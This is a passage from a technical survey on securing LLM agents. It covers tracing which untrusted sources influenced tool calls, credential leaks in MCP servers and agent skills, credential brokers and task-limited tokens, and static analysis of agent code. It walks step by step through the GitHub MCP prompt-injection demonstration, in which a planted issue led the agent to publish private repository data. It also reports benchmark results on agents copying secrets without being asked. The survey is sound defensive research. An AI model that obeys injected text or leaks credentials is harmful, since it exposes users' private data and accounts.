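With Claude Opus 4.6 running the agent, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547, but the flows did not necessarily become harder to detect. TaintBench labels each scenario by what is supposed to happen in it. If Opus ignores the planted text and never calls the sink, the benchmark counts a miss even though there was no flow to find.

Leaving aside alarms raised when no flow happened, recall is roughly a product:

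recall ≈ P(the flow happens) × P(the detector finds it, given that it happens).

A recall of 0.55 could mean that the flow happened in 60% of scenarios and NeuroTaint found 91% of those, or that it happened in 90% and NeuroTaint found 61%. The first would reflect well on both the model and the detector, while the second would reveal a serious weakness in the detector.

FIDES's recall also fell, from 0.540 to 0.295. Both tools lost a little over 40% of their recall despite working very differently, which suggests that most of the drop came from attacks the agent never carried out. The comparison is approximate because some of the original 200 scenarios seem to be missing from the Opus results, whose recall figures match counts out of 190 flows.

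Settling the matter would require labels based on what happened in each run. *AgentTriage* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records whether the agent attempted a call and whether the call ran, failed or was blocked. Its auditor uses an identifier to match each request to its result, because a logged request doesn't prove that the call ran.

AgentTriage also requires stricter evidence than NeuroTaint. It accepts a link only if the agent's software recorded one event as the parent of another, gave two events the same call identifier, or recorded which source field supplied an argument. Similar text and the order of events don't count as evidence. The diagnosis doesn't use a language model, so anyone with the same log, software version and policy can reproduce it exactly.

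AgentTriage got every required part of the diagnosis right in 85.8% of 120 cases from five agent systems, 17.5 percentage points more than the best alternative. About 3.6% of its claims lacked support in the log. When the log lacks required evidence, AgentTriage gives no answer. For the return to 4.1, it could confirm that the deployment ran, but it probably couldn't connect it to a customer's complaint that the agent had only read. Ying and colleagues leave tracing that kind of influence to other tools.

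### Predicting a different run or carrying it out

NeuroTaint's judge predicts what the agent would have done. One of Cai and colleagues' examples describes rerunning the agent, but the judge is prompted only for a prediction. Models are often bad at related tasks. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites a best accuracy of about 14% for language models that read a transcript and name the step that caused a failure. Naming one step among many is harder than answering yes or no about one call, so the figure doesn't apply directly to NeuroTaint, but the low accuracy is still a good reason to rerun the agent where possible.

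Shah's software keeps the run fixed up to a chosen step, has the same model make the decision at that step again, and lets the agent continue. It repeats this many times and compares how often the bad outcome occurs, because a model may choose differently each time even when nothing has changed.

Repeating an early step also repeats every decision after it, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. The software therefore picks the latest step at which a new decision still measurably changes the outcome. That step often comes before the harmful call. If the support agent had already decided to roll back a version, for example, the deployment call only carried out that decision.

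A full rerun can also diverge from the original for trivial reasons, such as the agent reading two files in a different order. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a defence that tests each call before it runs, avoids this by keeping all the agent's past actions fixed and changing only the tool results it saw. It then checks whether the model proposes an equivalent call.

NeuroTaint replaces the source with a placeholder, which removes everything in it, including facts the task may need. AttriGuard is designed to keep the facts and weaken the instructions, for example by turning "You should send the report" into a statement that the text recommends sending it. The difference matters when an engineer asks the agent to deploy the version named in a ticket. If a placeholder replaces the ticket, the agent has no version number, so the deployment call disappears even though it was legitimate.

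Running the agent again is reliable only if the saved state is complete. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this with 24 saved states from a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, using a fixed script in place of the language model. The restored run differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 states when it was 20%.

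The saved states had passed an exact comparison, and copies restored from the same state always agreed. The problem was that the snapshot didn't include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that too, all 24 runs matched the original. The task's final result was the same in every case, so checking only the outcome would have missed the problem.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers who blame a failure on something in an agent's history to change that history and run the agent again. Researchers should also report how closely a rerun with the unchanged history matches the original run. Models that run on a provider's servers may not allow exact replay, in which case researchers have to compare many runs with the original history to many with the changed one. A company would also need simulated tools, because a test rerun should not deploy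 anything to customers again.

### Joint and redundant causes

NeuroTaint neutralises one source at a time, which can mislead when several sources matter. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) uses a standard example from the philosophical literature, in which lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match. If the forest burns only when both happen, removing either one prevents the fire. But if either is enough to start the fire, removing one changes nothing, so a one-at-a-time test finds no cause.

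Suppose the support agent reads a customer's email and an outside ticket, both complaining about the current release, and then goes back a version:

| | Without the email | Without the ticket | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both complaints needed | no deployment | no deployment | no deployment |
| Either complaint enough | deployment | deployment | no deployment |

In the first row, NeuroTaint would report both sources, which is reasonable. In the second, a perfectly accurate judge would answer yes twice, so NeuroTaint would report no influence even though untrusted text caused the deployment. The simplest remedy is to neutralise all the untrusted sources together first. If the call then disappears, untrusted text influenced it, and the auditor can look for the source or combination responsible.

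Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, studied a related problem in which trusted information hides the influence of untrusted information. In their example, an agent has to email a contract to Alice, and its context includes her address from a trusted directory and an outdated address from memory. With both present, the agent picks the right one, and removing the old address doesn't change its choice. If the directory lookup fails, the agent may send the contract to the old address.

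One experiment tested this by removing trusted evidence from 450 tasks. In 2.4% of comparisons, the agent was right with everything present, wrong when only the trusted item was missing, and right again when the competing untrusted items were also removed. The tasks were built to provoke such errors, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. The results still show that an untrusted source can look harmless in one trace and affect the agent's action in another.

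The Shapley value, from game theory, divides responsibility by testing combinations. Let *v*(*R*) be the probability of the action when only the sources in *R* are present, and let *n* be the number of sources. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, give the value for source *i* as

φ(*i*) = Σ |*R*|! (*n* − |*R*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*v*(*R* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*R*)],

where the sum runs over every set *R* that doesn't contain *i*. With only the email and the ticket, this becomes

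φ(email) = ½[*v*(email) − *v*(neither)] + ½[*v*(both) − *v*(ticket)].

If either complaint is enough, φ(email) = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½. If both are needed, φ(email) = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½. The formula gives the email half the responsibility in both cases, so it corrects the missed influence but can't distinguish between them. The difference matters to the company because blocking one source is enough only when both complaints are needed. The table of removals shows which case applies.

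Shah tested a Shapley estimate on a synthetic failure that required two bad steps. The estimate assigned the steps 0.44 and 0.45, close to equal shares of the true total of 0.91. The single-step method overcounted because it assigned almost full responsibility to each step. These tests had known answers and simple structures, so they show that the calculation works but not how accurate it would be on real agents.

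The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because eight sources have 2⁸ = 256 combinations and 20 have more than a million. Wang and colleagues reduce the work by scoring groups of texts, keeping the groups that matter most and splitting them until single texts remain. On one question-answering dataset, their method found 89% of the texts an attacker had planted. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) reduces the number of model calls needed to estimate all the one-at-a-time scores, but those scores would still miss redundant causes.

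### Influence and permission

Even a correct finding of influence doesn't show that anything went wrong. *CausalArmor*, a defence from Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), measures how much each part *X* of the context supports an action *Y*:

Δ_*X* = log P(*Y* | context) − log P(*Y* | context without *X*).

In its basic setting, Kim and colleagues' method treats an action as suspicious if an untrusted text supports it more than the user's request does. They acknowledge that spreading the influence over several texts could lower each text's score.

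*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed this score and tested it on 24 authorised actions. For each action, a necessary value, such as Alice's account number for a payment to Alice, came from the user in one version and from a legitimate tool in the other. The action stayed the same, but in all 24 cases the score looked more like an attack when the value came from the tool. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one.

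Ahad and colleagues found no single threshold that separated authorised from unauthorised actions. When they set the threshold to flag no authorised actions, it caught only 12 of 48 unauthorised actions with one scoring model and 18 of 48 with another.

An auditor who finds that a customer's email influenced the return to 4.1 therefore has to compare the finding with the engineer's request and the company's policy. If the task was data-dependent, the email was supposed to influence the deployment.

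## Credentials in tool calls

The harm a customer's email can do through an agent depends on which credentials the agent can read or use. Agents can come across credentials in many places besides secrets files and tool servers. In tests, they often copied credentials somewhere new even when no attacker was involved.

### Where agents find credentials

| Place | How the credential gets there | How the agent comes across it |
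|---|---|---|
| Secrets and configuration files | Developers store an application's keys there | The agent opens the file or copies the folder |
| Environment variables | The operating system passes settings to each program | Scripts that the agent runs inherit them |
| MCP server configuration | The user enters a token when setting up the server | The server uses the token, and an agent with file access may read it |
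| Browser pages | Admin pages show keys beside ordinary data | The agent captures the whole page |
| Git history | Someone saved a key in the code and later deleted it | The agent reads old versions during a review |
| Script output | A developer left in a line that prints a token | The agent's software adds the output to the context |
| Logs and memory | The software records tool calls, errors and notes | The agent reads them during a later task |

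*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a key pasted into a chat can spread to the conversation history, logs, memory, generated code and error messages before the agent uses it. Replacing the key is then usually easier than finding every copy.

MCP servers need some way to check who is calling them. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) covers 7,973 live servers and reports that 29.0% relied on a static token or key, while 30.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing a password. Many of the others let anyone use their tools, including one that gave access to more than 5,000 customer records.

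Some developers have also published their keys by mistake. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) reports working API keys in the code of MCP servers, including a Google Gemini key in a spreadsheet tool. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes server owners who misunderstood a template on the directory mcp.so and put their own GitHub tokens in a public configuration example.

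### Credential leaks in agent skills

Skills often run on the user's machine with the user's permissions, so their scripts can read environment variables and configuration files. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a public marketplace. They searched the instructions and code for signs of credential handling, which left 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated environment with fake credentials, both normally and with an attacker's instructions in the content it processed. Three reviewers examined the 1,427 skills that showed suspicious behaviour and confirmed leaks in 520, or 3.1% of the sample.

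The reviewers judged 83 of these skills to be malicious. The other 437 contained 1,371 mistakes by their developers:

| Type of leak | Issues | Skills affected |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed in logs, debugging output or responses | 1,007 | 352 |
| Written into code, documentation or configuration | 249 | 107 |
| Passed insecurely, for example in a command's arguments | 110 | 77 |
| Left behind in temporary files, caches or command history | 5 | 5 |

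The first type accounts for 73.5% of the developers' mistakes and 59% of all 1,708 issues, including those in malicious skills. Developers often print a token to check that their code works and forget to remove the line. In an ordinary program, the token might appear only on the developer's screen or in a log, but an agent's software adds whatever a script prints to the context, where an attacker can extract it with a later prompt injection. A Google Workspace skill, for example, printed both an access token and the refresh token used to obtain new ones.

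Chen and colleagues say that 466 of the 520 skills leak during normal operation, but this is hard to reconcile with their test results. They found that 237 skills leaked in at most one of three normal runs, and classed them as vulnerable because they leaked under attack. They also found that after developers removed hard-coded credentials from their repositories, the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of the skills. A developer therefore has to cancel an exposed key as well as delete it.

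A later study of another registry reported far fewer printed credentials. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran static analysis on all 48,682 skills on ClawHub to find code that passes a credential to a print statement. The analysis flagged 433 skills with signs of a credential near the print statement, but when the researchers checked them by hand, only 22 printed a real secret. Others printed a host name, a masked preview or just the name of a key.

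The analysis also flagged 2,075 skills with no sign of a credential near the print statement. In a sample of 100 of these, six leaked a real secret, which suggests about 125 more leaks. In five of the six, the script had read the secret in a different function or file.

Together, the confirmed and estimated leaks amount to about 0.3% of ClawHub's skills, compared with 2.1% of the SkillsMP sample for the closest category. The gap may reflect differences between the registries, but the methods also differ. Chen and colleagues ran the skills with fake credentials in place, so they could catch secrets that appear only when a script runs. Their category is also broader because it includes responses from other services. Neither rate is a good guide to a company's own skills. Li, Guo and colleagues recommend removing secrets from script output before it enters the context, which is worthwhile at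 either rate. A scanner like theirs would be harder to rely on, because theirs raised about 20 alerts for each leak confirmed by hand.

### Copying secrets without an attacker

An agent can also copy a secret while doing an ordinary task with tools that work properly. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens without an attacker. It gives agents a simulated project and eight MCP servers, including ones for files, git, a database, a shell and a browser. Canaries that look like real keys are planted in files, database tables and internal web pages. The software flags a run if the agent reads a canary and later writes it across a boundary, such as to another server or location.

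The benchmark has 147 tasks. Of these, 108 each follow one of nine pathways, such as from a browser page to a local file. Another 27 cover the same pathways, but their wording doesn't direct the agent towards sensitive values. The remaining 12 are ordinary controls. Li, Sun and colleagues ran five models on various combinations of task and workspace, collecting 723 traces from each model and 3,615 in total.

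Some tasks can't be done properly without copying the secret. If a user says "copy everything" to a new folder, an agent that leaves out the keys has disobeyed. If the user asks for a handover document, the agent can write a good one without any keys in it. The researchers classed a task as requiring the secret only if it met all three of these conditions:

- the request implies copying the data as it is;
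- the agent can't separate the credentials from the requested content without breaking the instruction;
- an agent that replaced the credentials with placeholders would fail the task.

The task classifications were fixed before any model was run. Two outside reviewers later classified the 147 tasks independently and agreed with each other on 138.

GPT-5.4 copied a canary in 81.0% of the 63 runs where the task required it. It also did so in 13.5% of the 288 runs where it could have left the canary out. The researchers call this second figure the policy-violating rate, and it ranged from 11.5% to 41.3% across the five models:

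| Model | Policy-violating rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 78.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 27.1% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.5% | 71.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 41.3% | 92.2% |

MiniMax-M2.7 completed the most tasks but also had the highest policy-violation rate, so better task performance didn't mean safer handling of secrets.

The differences between pathways were even larger. For GPT-5.4, the overall copying rate ranged from 0% to 74.4%, but these figures include tasks that required the secret. The last column leaves those tasks out:

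| Pathway | All tasks | Avoidable copying only |
|---|---|---|
| Browser page to local file or database | 74.4% | 66.7% |
| Through several systems in turn | 46.2% | 12.5% |
| File to file | 30.8% | 0.0% |
| Database to file or knowledge graph | 28.2% | 15.2% |
| Configuration to script | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| Git history to file | 15.4% | 8.3% |
| File or database to shell command | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| File to document | 2.6% | 2.6% |
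| Secret seen by chance during other work | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Each pathway had only 39 runs, so the individual figures are imprecise; the 95% interval for the browser pathway is 58.9% to 85.4%. But that pathway had an overall rate of at least 66.7% for every language model. In a statistical analysis of the avoidable cases, the pathway alone accounted for 62.2% of the full statistical model's explanatory power (pseudo-*R*²), compared with 32.0% for the choice of language model.

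Li, Sun and colleagues suggest that browser pages are difficult because they mix keys with ordinary information. A database query can leave out the column of keys, but an agent that has captured a page has to find and remove the keys itself. When asked to write a monitoring report from an admin page, GPT-5.4 included a database password and a service token in all three runs. When given an explicit rule to redact such values, it left them out in all three runs and still finished the report.

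### How to read the MCPHunt rates

The policy-violating rates include some cases that a company might not consider credential leaks. In one task, GPT-5.4 wrote a status report that included the administrator's email address, which the benchmark counted as a canary. In another, the user asked the agent to update a database to match a staff directory. The agent copied API keys from the directory into a table that already held keys, and a user could reasonably have wanted it to do so.

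Many of the copies also stayed inside the simulated project. More people may read a key once it's copied into a local report, but it hasn't necessarily reached an outsider. The benchmark didn't test email, cloud storage or deployment systems, so it can't show how often the support agent would send the database key to a customer.

The benchmark finds only exact copies of a canary or of a core part at least 10 characters long, so it misses keys that the agent has encoded or otherwise transformed. To look for other missed leaks, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 review 150 runs in which the agent had read a secret but the software had found no leak. Opus flagged 12. Four exposed a fragment of a secret's value, and the other eight only mentioned what kind of secret existed or where it was. The check relied on one model's judgement, so it doesn't measure the true number of missed leaks.

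The researchers also wrote all the tasks themselves and ran each combination of task and workspace only once per model. All five models are now older releases. The large differences between models are a reason to test a new one before assuming it's safer.

### What prompt rules and a guard changed

The simplest defence is to tell the agent to leave secrets out. Li, Sun and colleagues tested three system prompts: a brief reminder about privacy, a set of specific redaction rules, and an explanation of the risk with examples of safe reports. For GPT-5.4, the policy-violating rate fell from 13.9% with no added prompt to 8.1%, 1.4% and 0.3% with the three prompts, respectively. The starting figure differs from the earlier 13.5% because it comes from a new set of runs. The agent completed about 80% of tasks throughout.

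The same prompts worked less well on other models. These figures come from a smaller set of runs and include copying that the task required:

| Model | No added prompt | Reminder | Specific rules | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.3% | 19.6% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47.2% | 47.2% | 25.0% | 12.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 50.9% | 48.1% | 30.6% | 26.9% |

Detailed prompt rules take little effort to add and are clearly worth having, but these tests measure only how well they prevent careless copying. The rules depend on the model following them, and a prompt injection can contain conflicting instructions.

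A guard outside the model doesn't rely on the model to handle secrets safely. Li, Sun and colleagues tested one on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using only the browser pathway. The guard checked each write for secrets the agent had read. Across 39 pairs of runs, 31 runs (79.5%) had an unsafe write without the guard and 20 (51.3%) had one with it. The 95% interval for the reduction is 10.8 to 48.8 percentage points. Task completion rose from 76.9% to 79.5% with the guard, a difference too small to mean much in a test of this size.

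The guard clearly helped, but it still let secrets through in about half the runs. One reason seems to be that it didn't treat a web-fetching tool as a source. In a larger comparison on the same model, all the remaining leaks were on the browser pathway, where secrets also came in through that tool. This comparison is less reliable than the pilot because the guarded runs took place three months later and mostly used different prompts. The researchers have also withdrawn an earlier claim that a simulated guard stopped all unsafe writes for four of the five models.

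### Rules against disclosure

To prevent disclosure, the agent's software should release a credential's value only to people and systems allowed to have it. It can remove the value just before a write or keep it out of the context.

Qu and colleagues propose that the software mark credentials when the agent reads them, keep the marks across sessions, and block write calls that would send marked data to an unauthorised destination. A simple guard can search outgoing text for the company's known keys. If the support agent's email to a customer contained the database key, the guard would replace the key with a placeholder and let the rest of the email go out.

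A text search misses keys that the agent has encoded or split into parts, as well as secrets the company hasn't registered. Label checks like those in FIDES would still catch an encoded key, but they bring back label creep. Redaction can also break tasks that need the key. If an engineer asks the agent to move an application to a new server, a configuration file full of placeholders won't work. The company then needs an approved way to transfer the credential itself.

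The agent rarely needs to see a key to use it. Under the second approach, the software gives the agent an opaque reference, a name or code that stands for the credential but doesn't contain it. In *Turn* (2026), a programming language for agents, a reference to a payment account contains only the provider's name. The language's own software fetches the real token when it sends the request. But it reads the token from an environment variable, so any other script with access to the same environment could presumably read it too.

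A broker is a separate program that holds credentials on the agent's behalf. *AI Identity* (2026) describes one version that makes the outside call itself and another that exchanges the agent's reference to a credential for a short-lived token that works for one call. The second version still gives the agent a credential, but one that is much less useful to an attacker.

Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, built a broker of the first kind. A web request goes through these steps:

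1. The agent asks to use a stored key for a specific purpose, such as sending data to one path on one website.
2. The broker checks the company's policy. If the policy allows the use, the broker returns a handle, which is a reference that expires and works only in the current session.
3. The agent sends the handle with the content of its request.
4. The broker checks that the handle is still valid and that the website, path and format of the request match what it approved.
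5. The broker adds the key, sends the request, and removes any credentials from the response before passing it back.

Each call also carries a sequence number, a one-time code and a timestamp, so nobody can copy an old call and send it again.

In tests with prompts designed to extract an API key, the key leaked in every trial when the agent had direct access to it and in none with CapSeal. CapSeal's broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a local web request. The tests provide little evidence about whether CapSeal prevents misuse, because attempts to use a credential outside its permitted purpose failed on every system, including the two without a broker. The scenarios used fixed prompts and scripts. The design also assumes that an attacker can't take over the computer that runs the broker.

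Kenney and colleagues, who work for the company that makes Corvic Security Vault, tested this commercial system from inside the environment where the agent's code runs. They ran 16 checks and found no credential in environment variables, the file locations they searched or the request as the agent's code saw it. The vault used a GitHub credential successfully on GitHub's site and didn't send it to the other sites they tried. A second connection leaked nothing, but the agent couldn't do its job because the vault put the key in the wrong part of the request.

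The checks didn't cover redirects, which might carry a credential from an approved site to a different one. Kenney and colleagues also acknowledge that the vault does little about credentials with too many permissions. It lowered the risk score for that problem only from 20 to 15 on their own scale of 1 to 25.

The support agent's deploy token already has this kind of protection because it stays on the MCP server. If the company put the database key behind a broker as well, a stranger could no longer extract the key from the context. The agent could still send a harmful query through the broker, or put customer records from a permitted query into an email.

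### Rules against misuse

To prevent misuse, the system holding a credential should use it only for actions the current task permits. Most tokens don't enforce this by themselves. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that OAuth typically uses bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them. The server can check that a token permits deployments, but not whether the engineer wanted this particular deployment.

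A company can limit what each token permits. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) lists OAuth extensions that restrict a token to one service or attach details of the permitted action to it. Another extension allows a token to identify both the user and the agent acting for them, so the service can check the two separately.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) tested tokens limited to a task. A model received a legitimate task, read content containing an attacker's instruction, and chose its next tool call. The software then submitted the same call with a broad token and with three kinds of narrow authorisation, so differences in the model's behaviour could not affect the comparison.

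Let *q* be the call, *t* the task and *I*ₜ the set of calls the task permits. The model is compromised if it chooses a call outside that set:

C(*q*, *t*) = 1 if *q* ∉ *I*ₜ, and 0 otherwise.

Harm under an authorisation policy *p* also requires the call to run:

H(*q*, *p*, *t*) = C(*q*, *t*) × [1 if *q* runs under *p*, and 0 otherwise].

Across 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments, five models chose 2,054 calls outside their tasks. With the broad token, 1,649 of these ran. The calls that ran made up between 8.9% and 37.8% of each model's valid decisions after it had read the attacker's text. With the narrow authorisations, none ran, and the service didn't refuse any permitted call.

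The narrow policies allowed zero harmful calls almost by definition, because a harmful call is one outside the task's permissions and these policies refuse every such call. Any other result would have meant a fault in the software. How often the models attempted calls outside the task's permissions is more informative. However, these were small models that run on a local computer, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the rates may be quite different for the larger models that companies use.

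The researcher also wrote the permissions for each task by hand. In practice, a company would have to work them out from requests like "fix the login failure", which doesn't specify the tools the agent will need. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent can't finish the task, and if they're too broad, they don't provide much protection.

Even sensible permissions allow some harmful calls that fall within the task. The engineer who asks for a fix may expect the support agent to deploy a version of this product, so the agent's token has to allow deployment. The tokens in Hagverdiyev's experiment restricted the action and the resource. A similar token would let the support agent deploy the right product even if the version number, 4.1, came from a customer's email. Adding the version to the token would prevent this, but only if someone had already chosen that version from a reliable source.

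A short lifetime limits how long a stolen token is useful. It does much less against a misled agent, which can misuse the token within seconds. It also wouldn't stop a poisoned note that the agent saved on Monday from misleading it on Thursday, because Thursday's task would come with a new token.

One authorisation in the experiment required the caller to prove that it held a private key as well as the token. A stolen token is useless without the key, but this requirement blocked no more harmful calls than the ordinary narrow token did, because a misled agent is still the token's rightful holder and can supply the proof.

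*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* describes a further problem, in which a permitted call can return something with permissions of its own. For example, an agent allowed to create a test account might receive a login that the original task's permissions did not cover. The software then has to determine what the agent may do with that login.

Integrity checks deal with calls that the token permits but the user didn't intend. Qu and colleagues require every action to be attributable to an instruction from an authenticated user. The user can also delegate. If they tell the agent to follow a recipe, for example, the agent may act on the recipe's instructions within that task. The integrity check on the deployment tool is one way to enforce this rule.

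These checks protect the choice of action better than the reasoning behind it. Qu and colleagues therefore add a requirement for the agent's judgement. If *J*(*q*, *d*) is its decision on request *q* after reading data *d*, and δ is added text that shouldn't affect the correct answer, then

*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*).

For example, a product review that praises itself shouldn't change which product a shopping agent chooses. No defence they assessed meets all their requirements. They say CaMeL fully enforces the rules on instructions and data flow, but the branch leak that Garby and colleagues found suggests its enforcement is incomplete. The judgement rule also doesn't protect against convincing lies. If the engineer asks the agent to restore the previous version when customers report a fault, a false report is relevant to the decision, so the rule allows it to affect the outcome.

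### The GitHub MCP server case

A demonstration from May 2025 involved both kinds of harm. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how the security company used Claude 4 Opus with the official GitHub MCP server on an account it had set up for the test. The account had a public repository and several private ones. The data moved as follows:

1. An outsider posted an issue in the public repository, as anyone on GitHub can. This was the untrusted source.
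2. The user asked the agent to look at the repository's open issues.
3. The agent fetched the issues through the MCP server, and the outsider's text entered the context.
4. The text led the agent to read the private repositories, using the server's access to the user's account.
5. Private information from those repositories entered the context.
6. The agent put the information in a pull request, a proposed change to the code, in the public repository. This was the sink, because anyone could read it.

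The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. Invariant Labs didn't report any leak of the GitHub token. The agent misused the token's access at step 4 and disclosed private data at step 6. A search for leaked keys would have found nothing, and hiding the token behind a broker wouldn't have helped because the agent didn't need to see the token to use it.

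heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that the attack didn't rely on a bug in the server. The agent could read the private repositories because the server worked through the user's account. A token limited to the public repository would have stopped the attack at step 4. If the user needed the agent to have access to both, a confidentiality label on the private data could have blocked the pull request at step 6. An integrity check there would also have worked, since the outsider's text was already in the context.

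Claude Desktop, the application in the demonstration, asked the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking. The company recommends its own monitoring software and a rule that allows an agent to use only one repository per session. The rule is easy to enforce because it only compares repository names in successive calls, but it would prevent legitimate work across two repositories. It also wouldn't stop an agent with memory from saving notes about a private repository in one session and using them in a public pull request in the next, unless the notes kept their labels.

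## Recovering dependency graphs from agent code

To set up label checks or narrow tokens, a company has to know which tools each agent can reach, including through other agents. It can work out much of this from the agent's source code, before the agent has run and produced a trace to audit.

### Why ordinary analysis misses the connections

Ordinary program analysis builds its graphs from explicit steps in the code, such as one function calling another or a value moving between variables. Most of an agent's structure isn't written that way. Developers often use a framework, a library such as LangGraph or the OpenAI Agents SDK that runs the agent loop for them, and they declare the parts for the framework to connect. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTFLOW*, give an example with two agents. In simplified form, it looks like this:

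```
session = SQLiteSession("ResearchMem")

@function_tool
def web_search(query): ...

send_email = HostedMCPTool(require_approval="always")

ops_agent = Agent(tools=[send_email])
research_agent = Agent(tools=[web_search],
                       handoffs=[handoff(ops_agent)])

Runner.run(research_agent, user_request, session=session)
```

The user asks for recent updates and wants a colleague notified. No line of this program calls `web_search`. The decorator above the function registers it as a tool, and the framework runs it if the model generates a call to it. No line calls the operations agent either, but the `handoff` entry allows the model to pass work to it. The agents share memory through the `session` object, even though the code never passes a variable between them.

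An analysis of ordinary calls and assignments could follow a query inside `web_search` but would miss the route from there to the email tool. Each framework also has to be handled separately because frameworks express the same ideas differently. LangGraph, for example, uses a workflow of nodes and edges.

### AgentFlow's three graphs

Wang and colleagues' tool, AgentFlow, translates programs from five frameworks into one format, the agent dependency graph. Its nodes are agents, prompts, models, capabilities (tools, MCP servers and skills), memory stores and control policies such as approval gates. Three graphs share these nodes:

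- The component graph links each agent to its prompt, model, tools and memory.
- The control-flow graph shows which tools an agent may call, which agents it may hand work to, and any gate in between.
- The data-flow graph shows where information may travel, for example from a prompt to an agent, from an agent into a tool's arguments, or through a shared memory.

To build them, AgentFlow first looks for framework constructs it knows, of which there are 143. It then traces each name back to its definition. This matters for the email tool, because the operations agent's tool list contains only the name `send_email`, while the approval setting is in the definition. Finally, it writes what it has learned as short facts and turns those into edges. The example produces these edges, among others:

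| In the code | Graph | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Search tool in the research agent's list | control flow | ResearchAgent → WebSearch |
| Handoff | control flow | ResearchAgent → OpsAgent |
| Message sent with the handoff | data flow | ResearchAgent → OpsAgent |
| Shared session | data flow | ResearchAgent → ResearchMem → OpsAgent |
| Email tool with approval setting | control flow | OpsAgent → ApprovalPolicy → SendEmail |
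| Email tool's arguments | data flow | OpsAgent → SendEmail |

### Searching for risky paths

AgentFlow's security query reports a prompt *p*, an agent *a* and a sensitive tool *c* if

*p* ⇝_data *a*, *a* ⇝_control *c*, and (*a*, *c*) ∈ E_arg.

The arrow ⇝ means a path of one or more edges, and E_arg is the set of data-flow edges from agents into tool arguments. The prompt must therefore be able to influence the agent, and the agent must be able to reach the tool and must itself supply the tool's arguments.

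In the example, the research agent's prompt can influence the operations agent through the handoff message or the shared session. If the email tool counts as sensitive, the query returns the research prompt, the operations agent and the email tool. The research agent can also reach the email tool through the operations agent, but it doesn't fill in the email's arguments, so the query omits it.

The approval gate doesn't remove the report, because the gate is a node on the control path and a path through it still counts. An auditor would have to notice the gate and decide whether a person is likely to catch a bad email there.

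The query also starts only from prompts, but a stranger's text usually arrives as a tool result. The graph already has the edges for this case because the search tool returns text to the research agent. If an auditor added WebSearch to the list of sources, the same query would find the path from a web page to an outgoing email. For the support agent, the auditor would need to add the tool that fetches customer email.

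### What AgentFlow found

Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 Python projects from GitHub. It reported risky paths in 238 of them, or 4.4%, with 4,357 separate findings. In 129 projects, the path ended at a tool that sends data out. The rate differed widely between frameworks:

| Framework | Projects | With a reported path | Data-flow constructs AgentFlow knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | 3,823 | 133 (3.5%) | 3 |
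| CrewAI | 947 | 10 (1.1%) | 4 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 442 | 63 (14.3%) | 12 |
| LlamaIndex | 146 | 27 (18.5%) | 7 |
| Semantic Kernel | 41 | 5 (12.2%) | 6 |

The two frameworks with the lowest rates are also the two for which AgentFlow recognizes the fewest data-flow constructs. Their programs may be safer, but I suspect AgentFlow is missing more of their flows.

Two of the researchers read the code behind 100 reports and judged 73 correct. In 25 of the 27 incorrect reports, the path was real, but AgentFlow overestimated the danger of the tool at the end. Thirteen of these tools accessed local files without changing or deleting anything, seven ran read-only database queries, and five were restricted calculators.

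A company looking for credentials should judge some of these 27 errors differently, because a tool that reads local files may be able to open a secrets file, and a read-only query can return a table of keys. Up to 20 of the errors might be worth investigating.

The researchers also checked 100 agents that had a privileged tool but no report, and found nine real risks. About 9% of such unreported agents therefore have one, so if the projects contained 2,000 of these agents, AgentFlow would have missed around 180. This rate doesn't mean that AgentFlow finds 91% of all risks. The causes of the nine misses included custom wrappers around shell commands, tools attached at runtime, and some of LangGraph's own ways of connecting state and tools.

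Wang and colleagues say that AgentFlow over-approximates by including every path the program permits, not only those the agent will take. The nine misses show that this holds only for constructs AgentFlow recognises. A tool it doesn't recognise has no node in the graph, so any risk estimate based on the graph will leave that tool out.

### Bills of materials for agents

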